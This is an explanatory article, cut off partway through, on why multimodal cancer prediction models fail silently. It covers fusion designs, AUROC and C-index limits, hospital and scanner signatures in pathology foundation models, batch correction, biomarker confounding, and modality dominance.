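# Robustness and failure detection in multimodal cancer models: why errors go unnoticed and how they can be flagged

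## What is a multimodal cancer model, and when does it fail silently?

A multimodal cancer model is a machine-learning system that combines several kinds of data (modalities) about one patient to diagnose a tumour or predict its course. Oncologists already combine data this way at meetings called tumour boards, where specialists review a patient's scans, tissue findings and gene results together.

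Most inputs fall into four groups. *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology* (Suresh, Parvathy and colleagues, 2026) surveys all four. Radiology supplies CT, MRI, PET and ultrasound scans. Pathology supplies whole-slide images, digital scans of thin, stained sections of tissue. Molecular tests show which genes carry mutations, which have extra or missing copies, and how active each gene is (its expression). Clinical records add written reports and simple facts such as age and tumour size.

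The model's output can be a class, such as the type of tumour. It can also be a biomarker status, meaning whether the tumour has a feature that matters for treatment, such as a particular mutation. Or it can be a survival risk, a number that is higher for patients predicted to relapse or die sooner.

A few of these models have reached the clinic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one, ArteraAI Breast, on 4 May 2026. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the software uses slides of a removed breast tumour along with the patient's age, the tumour's size and whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes. It computes a raw score and places patients who score above a single cut-off in the High risk group for distant metastasis and all others in the Low risk group. The same company's prostate test also accepts clinical data but is not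 multimodal. The FDA notes that the test includes these data in the printed report but does not use them in the prediction.

Most research models use data from a different source, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of slides and molecular data from more than 11,000 patients.

### From a slide to a score

After a surgeon removes a kidney tumour, the laboratory cuts a thin section, stains it and scans it. The image is far too large for a neural network to read at once. It can measure 150,000 by 150,000 pixels, according to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Co-Attention Transformer for Survival Prediction in Gigapixel Whole Slide Images*. The software therefore discards the areas of blank glass and cuts the tissue into square tiles, which were 256 pixels on a side in that study. Its patients had about 15,000 tiles each on average, and some had as many as 230,000.

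A network then converts each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the tile's appearance. Chen and colleagues used a network trained on ordinary photographs. Newer pipelines tend to use foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Some summarise the whole slide at once. *MIST* (Yavuz, Kahya and colleagues, 2026) uses one called TITAN, which reduces a slide to 768 numbers.

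The survival model is trained on patients' outcomes, without labels showing which parts of the tissue matter. It learns whatever features of the slide correlate with the outcome, whether or not a pathologist would consider them relevant.

The other modalities go through similar steps. In *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings*, Song, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2025) built a fairly complete pipeline on 7,982 TCGA patients with 32 kinds of cancer. One foundation model embeds the slides, another embeds gene expression, and a third embeds the pathologist's report after a language model shortens it. A Cox model, a standard statistical model of survival, then turns each modality's embedding into a risk score, and a final Cox model combines the scores. The team checked 40 of the shortened reports by hand and found errors, mostly small, in 24. Fixing them did not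 change how the model sorted patients by risk.

Neural networks often produce the survival risk in another way. Yavuz and colleagues divide follow-up into four intervals, and for each one the network predicts a hazard, the probability that the patient dies in that interval after surviving the earlier ones. If the hazards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of surviving the first interval is 0.9, the chance of surviving the first two is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chances of surviving through the third and fourth are 0.58 and 0.40. The risk score is minus the sum of these four probabilities, about −2.6. A sicker patient with hazards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 gets a higher score, about −1.5, which means more risk. The scores are used to rank patients and mean little on their own.

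### Three ways to combine the inputs

Fusion is the step at which the modalities become one prediction, and designs differ mainly in when it happens.

Early fusion combines the data before they enter the predictive model. *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, a 2026 review, gives the example of putting measurements from a CT scan and clinical variables in one list, which a single model takes as input. This approach is easy to build, but it works poorly when inputs have very different scales, and a missing input leaves part of the list empty.

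Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and combines only their predictions, as Song and colleagues do. People can inspect each model separately, and the system can sometimes still work when one is missing. But it has little chance to learn that a pattern in the tissue matters only alongside a certain mutation.

Co-attention uses one modality to weight the parts of another. Chen and colleagues sort genes into six groups by function, such as tumour suppression or cell growth, and use each group as a query to the slide. The network scores how well every tile matches the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the tile embeddings. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q holds the gene queries, K holds the tiles and d is the length of an embedding. The 15,000 tiles become six summaries of the slide, one for each gene group.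 Chen and colleagues call this early fusion, but *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2026 review, classes co-attention as "intermediate" fusion.

*Artificial intelligence–driven multimodal fusion for precision diagnosis and personalized management*, another 2026 review, reports that intermediate fusion is now the most common choice in oncology research and gives the best results in breast cancer. Its advantage seems less certain when models are tested on patients from elsewhere. Yavuz and colleagues trained several fusion designs on TCGA and tested them on outside patients, using the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of survival a model predicts correctly (0.5 is chance). On kidney cancer, a model that used only the slide scored 0.627, while the best of six standard fusion designs scored 0.602. On one type of lung cancer, the scores were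 0.545 and 0.533. Their own design did beat the slide-only model on all four cancers they tested. These gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the comparison used a simplified version of co-attention, so this is weak evidence against any one design, but adding gene data to a slide clearly did not guarantee a better prediction.

Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* that each added modality brings its own risk of missing data and of technical differences between laboratories. A model that does well on complete records may perform worse when one input is missing or comes from different hardware. It will usually still produce a score, even if the software has filled the gap with zeros.

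### What AUROC and the C-index measure

Developers mostly judge these models with two metrics, both of which measure how well a model ranks patients. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients relapse, with scores of 0.80 and 0.40, and three do not, with scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of one relapsing and one non-relapsing patient, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

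Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged, but no patient is above 0.50 any more. A clinic that uses 0.50 as its threshold would then miss both relapses instead of one.

The C-index extends the idea to survival times. Some patients' survival times are censored, meaning the patients were still alive when the study ended or lost contact with it earlier. If one patient died after four years and another was alive when last seen after two, nobody knows who lived longer, so the C-index leaves that pair out. When few patients die, few pairs can be compared. Yavuz and colleagues report a C-index of 0.669 on an outside colon cancer cohort of 101 patients, but warn that only about seven of them had died.

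A model can also get a good C-index from cancer type alone, because some cancers kill much faster than others. In the study by Song and colleagues, a model given only the cancer type reached 0.737 across all patients, while the best combination of slides, gene expression, reports and demographic data reached 0.795. Within each of the eight most common cancers, where cancer type can't help, the full multimodal model's C-index ranged from 0.626 to 0.840.

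Neither number shows which patient's prediction is wrong. Both are averages over pairs of patients, and computing them requires the true outcomes, which are unknown on the day of the prediction. A rare, extreme mistake also barely changes them. For example, suppose a test set has 100 patients who relapse and 900 who do not. If the model ranks 99 of the relapsing patients above everyone who stays well and the last one below everyone, the AUROC is still an excellent 0.99, even though the model gave a patient who relapsed the lowest risk of all 1,000.

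A model that ranks patients well can still make inaccurate predictions for individuals. Yost and colleagues discuss a bladder cancer model that ranked patients well but predicted the timing of events so poorly that its developers judged it "unsuitable for precise individual patient counseling".

### Loud and silent failures

Every model makes some errors, so it matters a lot whether they can be noticed from the model's output. A wrong prediction is a loud failure if the output shows doubt, so that a monitor or a clinician can catch it, and a silent failure if it looks as certain as a correct prediction.

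Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, turn this into a rule that a computer can apply. A wrong prediction is silent if the model's output f is at least a chosen distance κ from the decision threshold τ (|f − τ| ≥ κ), and loud if it is closer (|f − τ| < κ).

Suppose a relapse model has its threshold at 0.50 and the hospital sets κ at 0.10. A patient who will relapse gets a score of 0.47, so the model narrowly puts her in the wrong group. A rule that sends every score between 0.40 and 0.60 to a second reader would catch this error, but it would miss the error if her score were 0.03. Both errors lower the model's accuracy by the same amount.

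The monitor can run without the true outcome, which is needed to sort errors into loud and silent. It flags every score near the threshold, including those that give correct predictions. A larger κ therefore makes more errors loud but gives the second reader more cases to review.

Bui and colleagues developed the rule for heart disease and apply it only to predictions that were right with all the inputs and became wrong when one was missing. Their model uses an ultrasound of the heart and an ECG to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The threshold is 40%. So far they have computed the loud-silent split only on synthetic data, where losing the ultrasound reduced accuracy about three times as much as losing the ECG, but the silent share of the resulting errors was almost the same (0.31 and 0.32). This suggests that the most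 valuable input need not be the most dangerous one to lose, at least in data whose structure the researchers chose. On 245 real test cases, removing the ultrasound raised the average error from 10.3 to 18.6 percentage points, but they have not yet calculated how many of those errors were silent. The figure of "about a third" is therefore not an estimate for real heart patients or for cancer.

The definition also works for cancer models, because it needs only a score and a threshold, but it has two weaknesses. First, as Bui and colleagues say, margin is not calibrated confidence. A score of 0.03 is far from the threshold, but that does not mean the chance of relapse is 3%. Second, a survival risk score such as −2.6 has no margin until someone sets a cut-off.

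ArteraAI Breast has such a cut-off. According to the FDA's summary, the company scanned the same 50 tumour samples on two models of scanner, and six or seven samples, depending on the scanner, counted as borderline. The test classed 25 samples as Low with one scanner and 26 with the other, so at least one tumour changed category. A report that gave only "Low" or "High" would not show how close a patient was to the cut-off, but this test's report also includes the score.

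### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Papers on trustworthy AI tend to use the following terms loosely, and a good result on one can be mistaken for a good result on another.

- Robustness means that a model keeps making few errors when conditions change, for instance at a new hospital.
- Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so that predictions made at 80% are right 80% of the time.
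- Failure detection means scoring each prediction so that wrong ones can be separated from right ones when the true answer is unknown.
- Out-of-distribution detection means spotting cases unlike anything in the training data.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat robustness and failure detection as two parts of the same task, preventing errors and then catching those that remain. A model can be good at one without the other. Suppose a robust model gets 94 of 100 patients right at a new hospital but reports 99% confidence for all of them. Its six errors are silent because they have the same confidence as its correct answers. A second, more fragile model gets only 75 right, but its confidence is below 60% on all 25 errors and above 60% on every correct answer, so a pathologist who rereads the low-confidence cases will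 see every mistake.

Calibration is independent of both robustness and failure detection. A model that reports 80% confidence for all 100 patients and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify the 20 errors. A model that reports 99% on its 80 correct answers and 95% on its 20 errors is poorly calibrated, yet a cut-off at 97% catches every error. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a hospital that only wants to filter out doubtful cases needs confidence scores that rank correct answers above errors, but doesn't need calibration. Calibration matters when a person will act on the number itself. It doesn't imply robustness either, since a model that reports 50% confidence at a new hospital and is right half the time is calibrated but too inaccurate to be useful.

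Out-of-distribution detection identifies unusual inputs, which are not always the ones a model gets wrong. A detector may flag a slide from an unfamiliar scanner that the model diagnosed correctly, and pass an ordinary-looking slide that it misdiagnosed. Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers often present such detectors as a way to catch errors but then test them only on whether they spot outliers. Spotting outliers does catch errors when the tumour type is entirely new to the model, because none of the answers the model can give is correct.

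The difference shows up on tissue slides in their benchmark of single-input image classifiers. On slides that differed from the training data, they compared a score based on distance from the training data with the classifier's ordinary confidence. The error rate among the kept cases, averaged over all possible shares of cases kept (AURC), was 9.5% with the distance score and 6.3% with ordinary confidence.

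## Has the model learned the tumour or the hospital?

Slides that differ from the training data often come from a different hospital. Every hospital leaves recognisable traces on its slides, known as a site signature, and a model can learn to use these traces instead of features of the disease.

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) lists the steps that leave traces of the hospital in a slide image. The laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, and each method produces its own artefacts. Technicians then stain the section with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that colour cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink. The exact shades depend on the dye recipe and how long the tissue is stained. Scanners also differ in colour calibration, resolution and image compression.

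Patients also differ between hospitals. Howard and colleagues found that the hospitals that gave breast cancer slides to TCGA differed significantly in their patients' age, ancestry, hormone receptor status, mutations in the gene *TP53* and three-year progression-free survival. Tumour stage varied by hospital in all six cancers they examined. Knowing which hospital a slide came from therefore helps predict the patient's outcome, even without examining the tissue.

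### Scoring 80% without looking at the tumour

Suppose a model has to predict a mutation in 200 patients, 100 from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 80 patients have the mutation, and at hospital B, 20 do. The model learns only to tell the hospitals apart, and predicts "mutated" for every slide from A and "not mutated" for every slide from B. It is right for 80 patients at each hospital, so its accuracy is 80% and its AUROC is 0.80.

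Randomly splitting the patients into training and test sets does not expose the problem, because both sets contain slides from both hospitals in the same proportions. Collecting more patients from A and B doesn't help either. The model fails only where hospital and mutation are unrelated. If half the patients at each hospital had the mutation, its accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

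The model's errors also go unnoticed, even if its scores are calibrated. It gives every patient at hospital A a score of 0.80 and every patient at hospital B a score of 0.20, so the 20 patients at B who have the mutation get the same score as the 80 who don't. Neither score is near a threshold of 0.50, so no patient is flagged for review.

Real models are rarely this extreme. They probably rely partly on tumour biology and partly on features that identify the hospital, and a single accuracy figure does not show how much each contributes.

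### What happened when the test hospitals were new

Howard and colleagues trained a neural network on slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients to identify which hospital each slide came from. Its AUROC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. A network that used the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so differences in patient mix explain little of the first network's performance. Staining and other technical traces are the likelier reason.

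They then compared two forms of cross-validation, in which researchers divide the patients into groups called folds, train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out and repeat until every fold has been tested. The usual form spreads each hospital's patients over all the folds. Preserved-site cross-validation keeps each hospital's patients in a single fold, so a model is never tested on a hospital it trained on. Keeping hospitals whole can leave one fold with most of the mutated tumours, which would distort the test, so the team used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to find the grouping of hospitals that made the folds as similar as possible.

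Across 58 features, such as mutations, tumour grade and survival, AUROC fell by 0.069 on average when models were tested on hospitals absent from the training data. The usual method had found 56 of the features predictable. Performance fell for 51 of these, and 20 were no longer detectable.

Scores mostly changed little for features with a visible basis in the tissue, including hormone receptor status in breast cancer and tumour grade in kidney cancer. The score for predicting ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507. In lung adenocarcinoma, the score for predicting a rearrangement of the gene *ALK*, which matters for the choice of drugs, fell from 0.637 to 0.417. The score for predicting three-year progression-free survival in squamous lung cancer fell from 0.589 to 0.485. The survival result is the most worrying for multimodal models because most of them predict survival.

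A drop in performance under preserved-site validation does not prove that a model relied on the hospital. Some of the mutations were so rare that chance could change the results a lot, and the colorectal folds were uneven because few hospitals had contributed. Preserved-site validation can also hide a true link between tissue and mutation if that link occurs at only one hospital. Even so, it is an easy check that needs no new data, and a result that fails it is unlikely to hold at other hospitals.

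### The dispute over multimodal gains

In a 2022 study of 14 TCGA cancers, Richard Chen and his colleagues reported that combining slides with molecular data improved survival prediction. Frederick Howard, Jakob Kather and Alexander Pearson questioned the result in a 2023 letter to *Cancer Cell*, *Multimodal deep learning*, asking whether the improvement was real or "a reflection of batch effect", meaning a technical difference between groups of samples.

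Models with several inputs may be more likely to learn the hospital instead of the tumour. Gene measurements have their own batch effects, because hundreds of sites sent samples to TCGA and more than one laboratory sequenced them. A fused model could therefore identify the hospital from either the slide or the gene data, and use it to predict survival, which differs between hospitals. But a slide alone already identifies the hospital almost perfectly. Gene data can't add much to that, so a gain over a slide-only model could well come from biology.

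Testing both models on hospitals they have never seen would help settle the matter. If the fused model keeps its lead there, it isn't just better at recognising the training hospitals. In the outside tests by Yavuz and colleagues, standard fusion designs did no better on kidney cancer than models using the slide alone, which gives some reason to take the letter's question seriously.

### Foundation models still encode the hospital

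Howard and colleagues trained their networks before large pathology foundation models existed. Many researchers hoped that pretraining on slides from many laboratories would make the newer models insensitive to differences in staining.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this on 2,000 tiles from five cancers and five TCGA hospitals. For each tile they found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many of these neighbours showed the same cancer and how many came from the same hospital. The Robustness Index is the first total divided by the second:

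R_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here i runs over all the tiles, j runs over the k nearest neighbours of tile i, y is the cancer type and c is the hospital. The function 1(·) equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If tiles share their cancer type with an average of 30 of their 50 nearest neighbours and their hospital with an average of 40, the index is 0.75. A value below one means that neighbouring tiles share a hospital more often than they share a cancer type.

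Of the ten foundation models in the study, only Virchow2 scored above one, at 1.20. Its predecessor, Virchow, scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. For every foundation model, a simple classifier using the embeddings identified the hospital with at least 93% accuracy, but it identified the cancer type with only 69% to 83% accuracy.

A neighbour that shares both the cancer and the hospital counts in both of the index's totals, which moves the ratio towards one. The index also depends on k, the number of neighbours. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses 25 neighbours instead of 50, so its scores are not directly comparable.

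An embedding can contain hospital information without causing errors if the final classifier ignores it. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the errors themselves. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among its neighbours, and looked at the neighbours whose labels had produced a wrong answer. With five hospitals, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the tile's own hospital by chance. For Phikon-v2, the figure was over 95% among the closest neighbours. The classifier was confusing breast and colon tissue because the tile resembled slides of the other tissue from the same hospital.

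The team also tested logistic regression, which might avoid the problem because it can learn to ignore parts of the embedding. It tended to fail on the same tiles that had misled the nearest-neighbour method, which suggests that the hospital affected it too, although this is only a correlation.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues have since run a larger test called PathoROB, with 20 foundation models, about 100,000 tiles and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it, the hospital could be predicted from the models' embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one silent failure like that in the two-hospital example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

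PathoROB uses a revised index on which a fully robust model would score 1. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. The ranking of models seems fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a different measure, and its rankings of 20 models on three benchmarks agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.90.

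It is less clear whether bigger models will solve the problem. Kömen and colleagues found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692). But *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested models on images altered in eleven realistic ways and found diminishing returns from size, with medium-sized models doing as well as larger ones or better. Diverse training data may matter more than the number of parameters.

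### A different scanner is enough

When a model does worse at a new hospital, it is hard to tell whether the patients, the staining or the scanner caused the drop. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) isolated the scanner's effect by using five machines to scan each of 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital. Each slide's tissue and stain were the same in all five scans, so any difference in a model's output had to come from the scanning.

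The researchers compared 13 pathology foundation models and one network trained on ordinary photographs. They used each model's embeddings to train classifiers on TCGA to predict tumour grade and the status of three routine breast cancer markers, then ran the classifiers on all five versions of the Stockholm slides. AUROC stayed much the same from scanner to scanner, but the predicted probabilities shifted systematically, and none of the 14 models was reliably robust.

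AUROC does not change under such a shift as long as the patients stay in the same order. If a second scanner lowers every score by 0.10, a marker-positive patient's score drops from 0.55 to 0.45, below a threshold of 0.50. A monitor that flags scores near the threshold would still catch this error. If the scanner lowers the scores by 0.30 instead, her score drops to 0.25, and the error goes unnoticed because the score is too far from the threshold to be flagged.

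*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) points out that, in a clinic, the same threshold will find a different share of the positive cases on each scanner. Methods that set a cut-off from past cases and are meant to guarantee a fixed error rate, such as conformal prediction, have the same problem.

Earlier work had found much larger effects. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained a standard network to find dividing cells in breast tumours. Its F1 score was 0.683 on images from the scanner it had trained on and 0.325 when it had trained on a different one. F1 combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the decision threshold, so some of that drop may have been the same shift in scores that Thiringer and colleagues found.

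In the Stockholm study, models trained on images paired with text seemed more robust than the others, and BIFOLD reports the same for PathoROB. But these models were not among the best at the prediction tasks in the Stockholm study, so choosing one for its robustness might mean giving up some accuracy.

### Traces of a single slide

Ebbert and Della Corte found signatures even within one hospital. They cut nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at Radboud in the Netherlands, into 2,770 labelled patches. The task was to separate benign tissue from the Gleason patterns, which pathologists use to grade how abnormal prostate glands look. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 helps doctors decide whether to treat a patient or only monitor them.

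When a classifier was trained and tested on patches from the same slide, its accuracy was 72–80%, depending on the foundation model. On patches from a slide not used in training, its accuracy was 47–60%. The embeddings could also be used to identify which of the nine slides a patch came from with 81–90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

Some of this is biological rather than a technical artefact, because each slide came from a different patient and patches from the same tumour resemble each other more than they resemble patches from someone else's. HistoEncoder, a model trained only on prostate tissue, was the best at identifying which slide a patch came from and also the most accurate on unseen slides, though the comparison is not entirely fair because HistoEncoder used larger patches. An embedding can therefore carry a strong slide signature and still be useful. The study is a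 good warning against putting patches from one slide in both the training and test sets, but it used nine slides from one hospital, so it can't show what happens at another.

### A multimodal model at an unseen hospital

Kim and Hwang (2026), in *CRUX*, provide the most direct evidence on multimodal models. They studied 2,157 patients who had surgery for non-small cell lung cancer at five South Korean hospitals, training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth, which had 446 patients. Each patient had a CT scan, a slide and a template sentence that gave only age, sex, smoking history and the tumour's location in the lung. A biomedical language model turned the sentence into embeddings.

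These are the C-indices for some of the models they compared. "Joined" means the model puts summaries of the inputs side by side before predicting.

| Inputs | Training hospitals (cross-validation) | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.607 | 0.584 |
| Slide | 0.777 | 0.616 |
| Text | 0.714 | 0.732 |
| CT and slide, joined | 0.788 | 0.552 |
| Slide and text, joined | 0.788 | 0.686 |
| All three, joined | 0.792 | 0.749 |
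| All three, CRUX | 0.819 | 0.761 |

At the training hospitals, the slide was the best single input, and adding the CT scan seemed to help a little. At the unseen hospital, the combination did worse than either image alone. A developer with data from only the first four hospitals would have had no reason to expect this.

CRUX is designed to prevent the problem by keeping the scan and the slide from interacting directly. It first uses the text embeddings and a few extra learned embeddings to collect information from each image. The two resulting summaries then exchange information, and the result goes back to the images before the final prediction. Kim and Hwang call this exchange point a hub.

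Rebuilding the model with CT as the hub instead of text lowered the C-index at the unseen hospital from 0.761 to 0.732, and using the slide as the hub lowered it to 0.680. A classifier trained only on the hub's embeddings separated the unseen hospital from the others perfectly when the slide was the hub (AUROC 1.00). Its AUROC was 0.726 with CT and 0.542 with text, which is close to guessing.

The text result is weaker than it looks, however. Kim and Hwang chose the fifth hospital partly because its patients did not differ significantly from the others in age, sex or smoking history. Those are three of the four facts in the text, so the text contained little that could help a classifier identify the hospital. A hospital with much older patients might have been easier to identify.

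The fifth hospital also had sicker patients. About 13% died of their cancer during follow-up, compared with 6.5% at the other four, so staining may not explain the whole drop in performance on slides. Still, the text model did slightly better there than at the training hospitals, so the change in patients did not reduce performance on every type of input.

CRUX's lead is tiny. A model that combined only the slide and the text, using a form of cross-attention, reached 0.758, and the test set contained only about 58 deaths. An ordinary Cox model scored 0.768 when given nine clinical variables that included tumour stage and subtype. Kim and Hwang deliberately left these out because doctors work them out from the same scans and slides. That is reasonable for studying fusion, but a clinic that already records the stage would have got slightly better predictions without giving the model any images.

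### What correction removes and what it leaves

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, and after each one a network could still recognise the hospital with an average AUROC above 0.85. Normalisation reduces some colour differences but has little effect on texture, the way neighbouring pixels vary. Ebbert and Della Corte instead converted their patches to greyscale. The slide could still be identified from the embeddings, and accuracy on unseen slides fell by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

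Normalisation helps somewhat. Without it, 36% of the features that had seemed predictable in TCGA were undetectable at new hospitals, compared with 17.5% after Macenko normalisation, a common method. Howard and colleagues recommend using it for that reason. They warn against also normalising texture, because it is closely tied to the tumour's biology.

Another approach corrects the embeddings instead of the image. ComBat is a statistical method that biologists use on gene measurements. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* notes that such methods are made for tables of numbers, which limits their use on slides, but embeddings can be arranged in such a table. For each number in the embedding, ComBat estimates how far a hospital's values sit from the overall average and how widely they spread. It then removes both differences. In simplified form, the corrected value is

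x′ = (x − α − γₕ)/δₕ + α

where α is the overall average, γₕ is the shift at hospital h and δₕ is its relative spread. For hospitals with few samples, the method pulls the estimates of γₕ and δₕ towards those of the other features, so that a handful of odd slides doesn't cause a large correction.

But hospitals also differ for biological reasons. Suppose hospitals A and B again have mutation rates of 80% and 20%, and one number in the embedding is 10 for every mutated tumour and 0 for every other, with no technical difference between the hospitals. The average is 8 at A and 2 at B, so a correction that equalises the averages subtracts 3 at A and adds 3 at B. Mutated tumours now have a value of 7 at A and 13 at B, while the others have −3 and 3. The average gap between mutated and unmutated tumours has shrunk from 10 to 6.4, and identical tumours get different values depending on the hospital.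 If every patient at A had the mutation and nobody at B did, the correction would erase the gap.

ComBat can avoid this if the user supplies each patient's mutation status, so that it corrects only what the mutation doesn't explain. That works for research data, where the status is already known, but not for a new patient, whose mutation status is what the model is supposed to predict.

Because of this overlap, de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence from an embedding afterwards without bias. The results so far are mixed. Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction and still found drops in performance between medical centres, although BIFOLD describes the reduction in risk as substantial. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, but for white blood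 cells rather than tumours. Its method deletes the three directions in the embedding along which scanners differ most. This raised average F1 on new scanners by 0.063 with no loss on the original one. General image models gained the most and a model built for blood cells gained very little, so some scanner effects evidently don't lie along a few directions.

Developers can also change the training itself by making it adversarial, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) does for pathology. One network learns to predict the hospital from the embedding, and another adjusts the embedding until the prediction fails. As with ComBat, if one hospital treats most of the advanced cancers, removing information about the hospital may also remove some of the signs of advanced cancer.

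Fine-tuning the foundation model looks more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a new fine-tuning method raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on other tasks also improved, so there was no sign that the method had removed useful biological information. But the index only measures which tiles lie close together in the model's embedding space, so a better score does not show how many confident errors remain.

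*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours. The foundation models were more robust to new stains and scanners when the training set included a small number of slides with varied staining.

The most direct way to remove the shortcut is to balance the data by selecting patients so that half of those at each hospital have the mutation. Recognising the hospital then no longer helps the model predict the mutation. In the example with hospitals A and B, this means keeping 20 mutated and 20 unmutated patients from each, or 80 of the original 200. Few cancer datasets are large enough to lose 60% of their patients, and balancing one outcome leaves others, such as stage or survival, as uneven across hospitals as before.

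*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* compared models that detect microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair, in colorectal tumours. Weak staining tended to reduce performance slightly, but some models showed the opposite pattern, and more accurate models were not always more robust. A hospital therefore has to test the model it plans to use on its own stained slides.

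### A shortcut that works at every hospital

Some shortcuts have nothing to do with the hospital, so these corrections won't remove them. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict biomarkers from slides. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to CLP Magazine. Biomarkers often occur together, and the team found that models learn the combination instead of the single biomarker they are supposed to detect. A model's accuracy for one biomarker varied substantially depending on which others the patient had.

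For example, colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability have mutations in the gene *BRAF* more often than other colorectal tumours. Suppose a test set contains 100 tumours with the instability, 40 of which have a *BRAF* mutation, and 100 without it, 5 of which do. A model that detects only the instability gets an AUROC of 0.75 for the mutation, but within each group it is no better than guessing.

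Preserved-site validation would not reveal whether a model predicts *BRAF* status from signs of microsatellite instability, because *BRAF* mutation and instability tend to occur together at new hospitals too. Howard and colleagues found that both remained detectable in colorectal cancer when the models were tested on hospitals left out of training. This is good evidence that the models had learned something about the tumour, but it does not show that the *BRAF* model was detecting effects of the *BRAF* mutation itself.

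A developer can check by calculating the AUROC separately for tumours with and without the instability, provided someone has measured both features. This matters most for patients who don't fit the usual pattern, such as the five in the example who have the mutation without the instability. They would get the same low score as the 95 who have neither.

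## Does the model use all of its inputs?

A multimodal model can also take a shortcut by learning to predict from one modality and making little use of the rest. Researchers call this modality dominance, or modality collapse when the other inputs contribute almost nothing. A hospital that buys a model for slides, gene data and written reports may get one that relies almost entirely on the reports.

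### How one input takes over

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are on the training patients. When several modalities feed one prediction, they share one loss. If the network lowers that loss quickly using one modality, less error is left to correct by learning from the others.

Suppose a network computes one score from the slide and another from the pathology report, adds them, and converts the sum into a probability p of relapse. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, both parts of the network receive a correction proportional to p − y, where y is 1 if the patient relapsed and 0 if not. Reports are easy to learn from because they often state the tumour's grade in plain words. For a patient who relapsed, p starts at about 0.50, and once the report has raised it to 0.95, the size of p − y has fallen from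 0.50 to 0.05. The part that reads the slide then receives a correction a tenth of the original size, even if it has learned almost nothing.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, call this the greedy learner hypothesis: a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. They tested it on coloured digits, 3D objects and hand gestures, not on medical data. Their networks had one branch per input, and the branches exchanged information at several layers. To see how much one branch needed the other, the team replaced the information coming from the other branch with its average over the training set. The loss of accuracy gives the conditional utilisation rate:

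u(A | B) = (accuracy with A and B − accuracy with B alone) / accuracy with A and B

Both accuracies come from the branch that reads B. If that branch is right 80% of the time with information from A and 30% of the time without it, the rate for A is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.63. In a gesture model that used colour video and depth measurements, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, so the model was nearly as accurate without the colour video.

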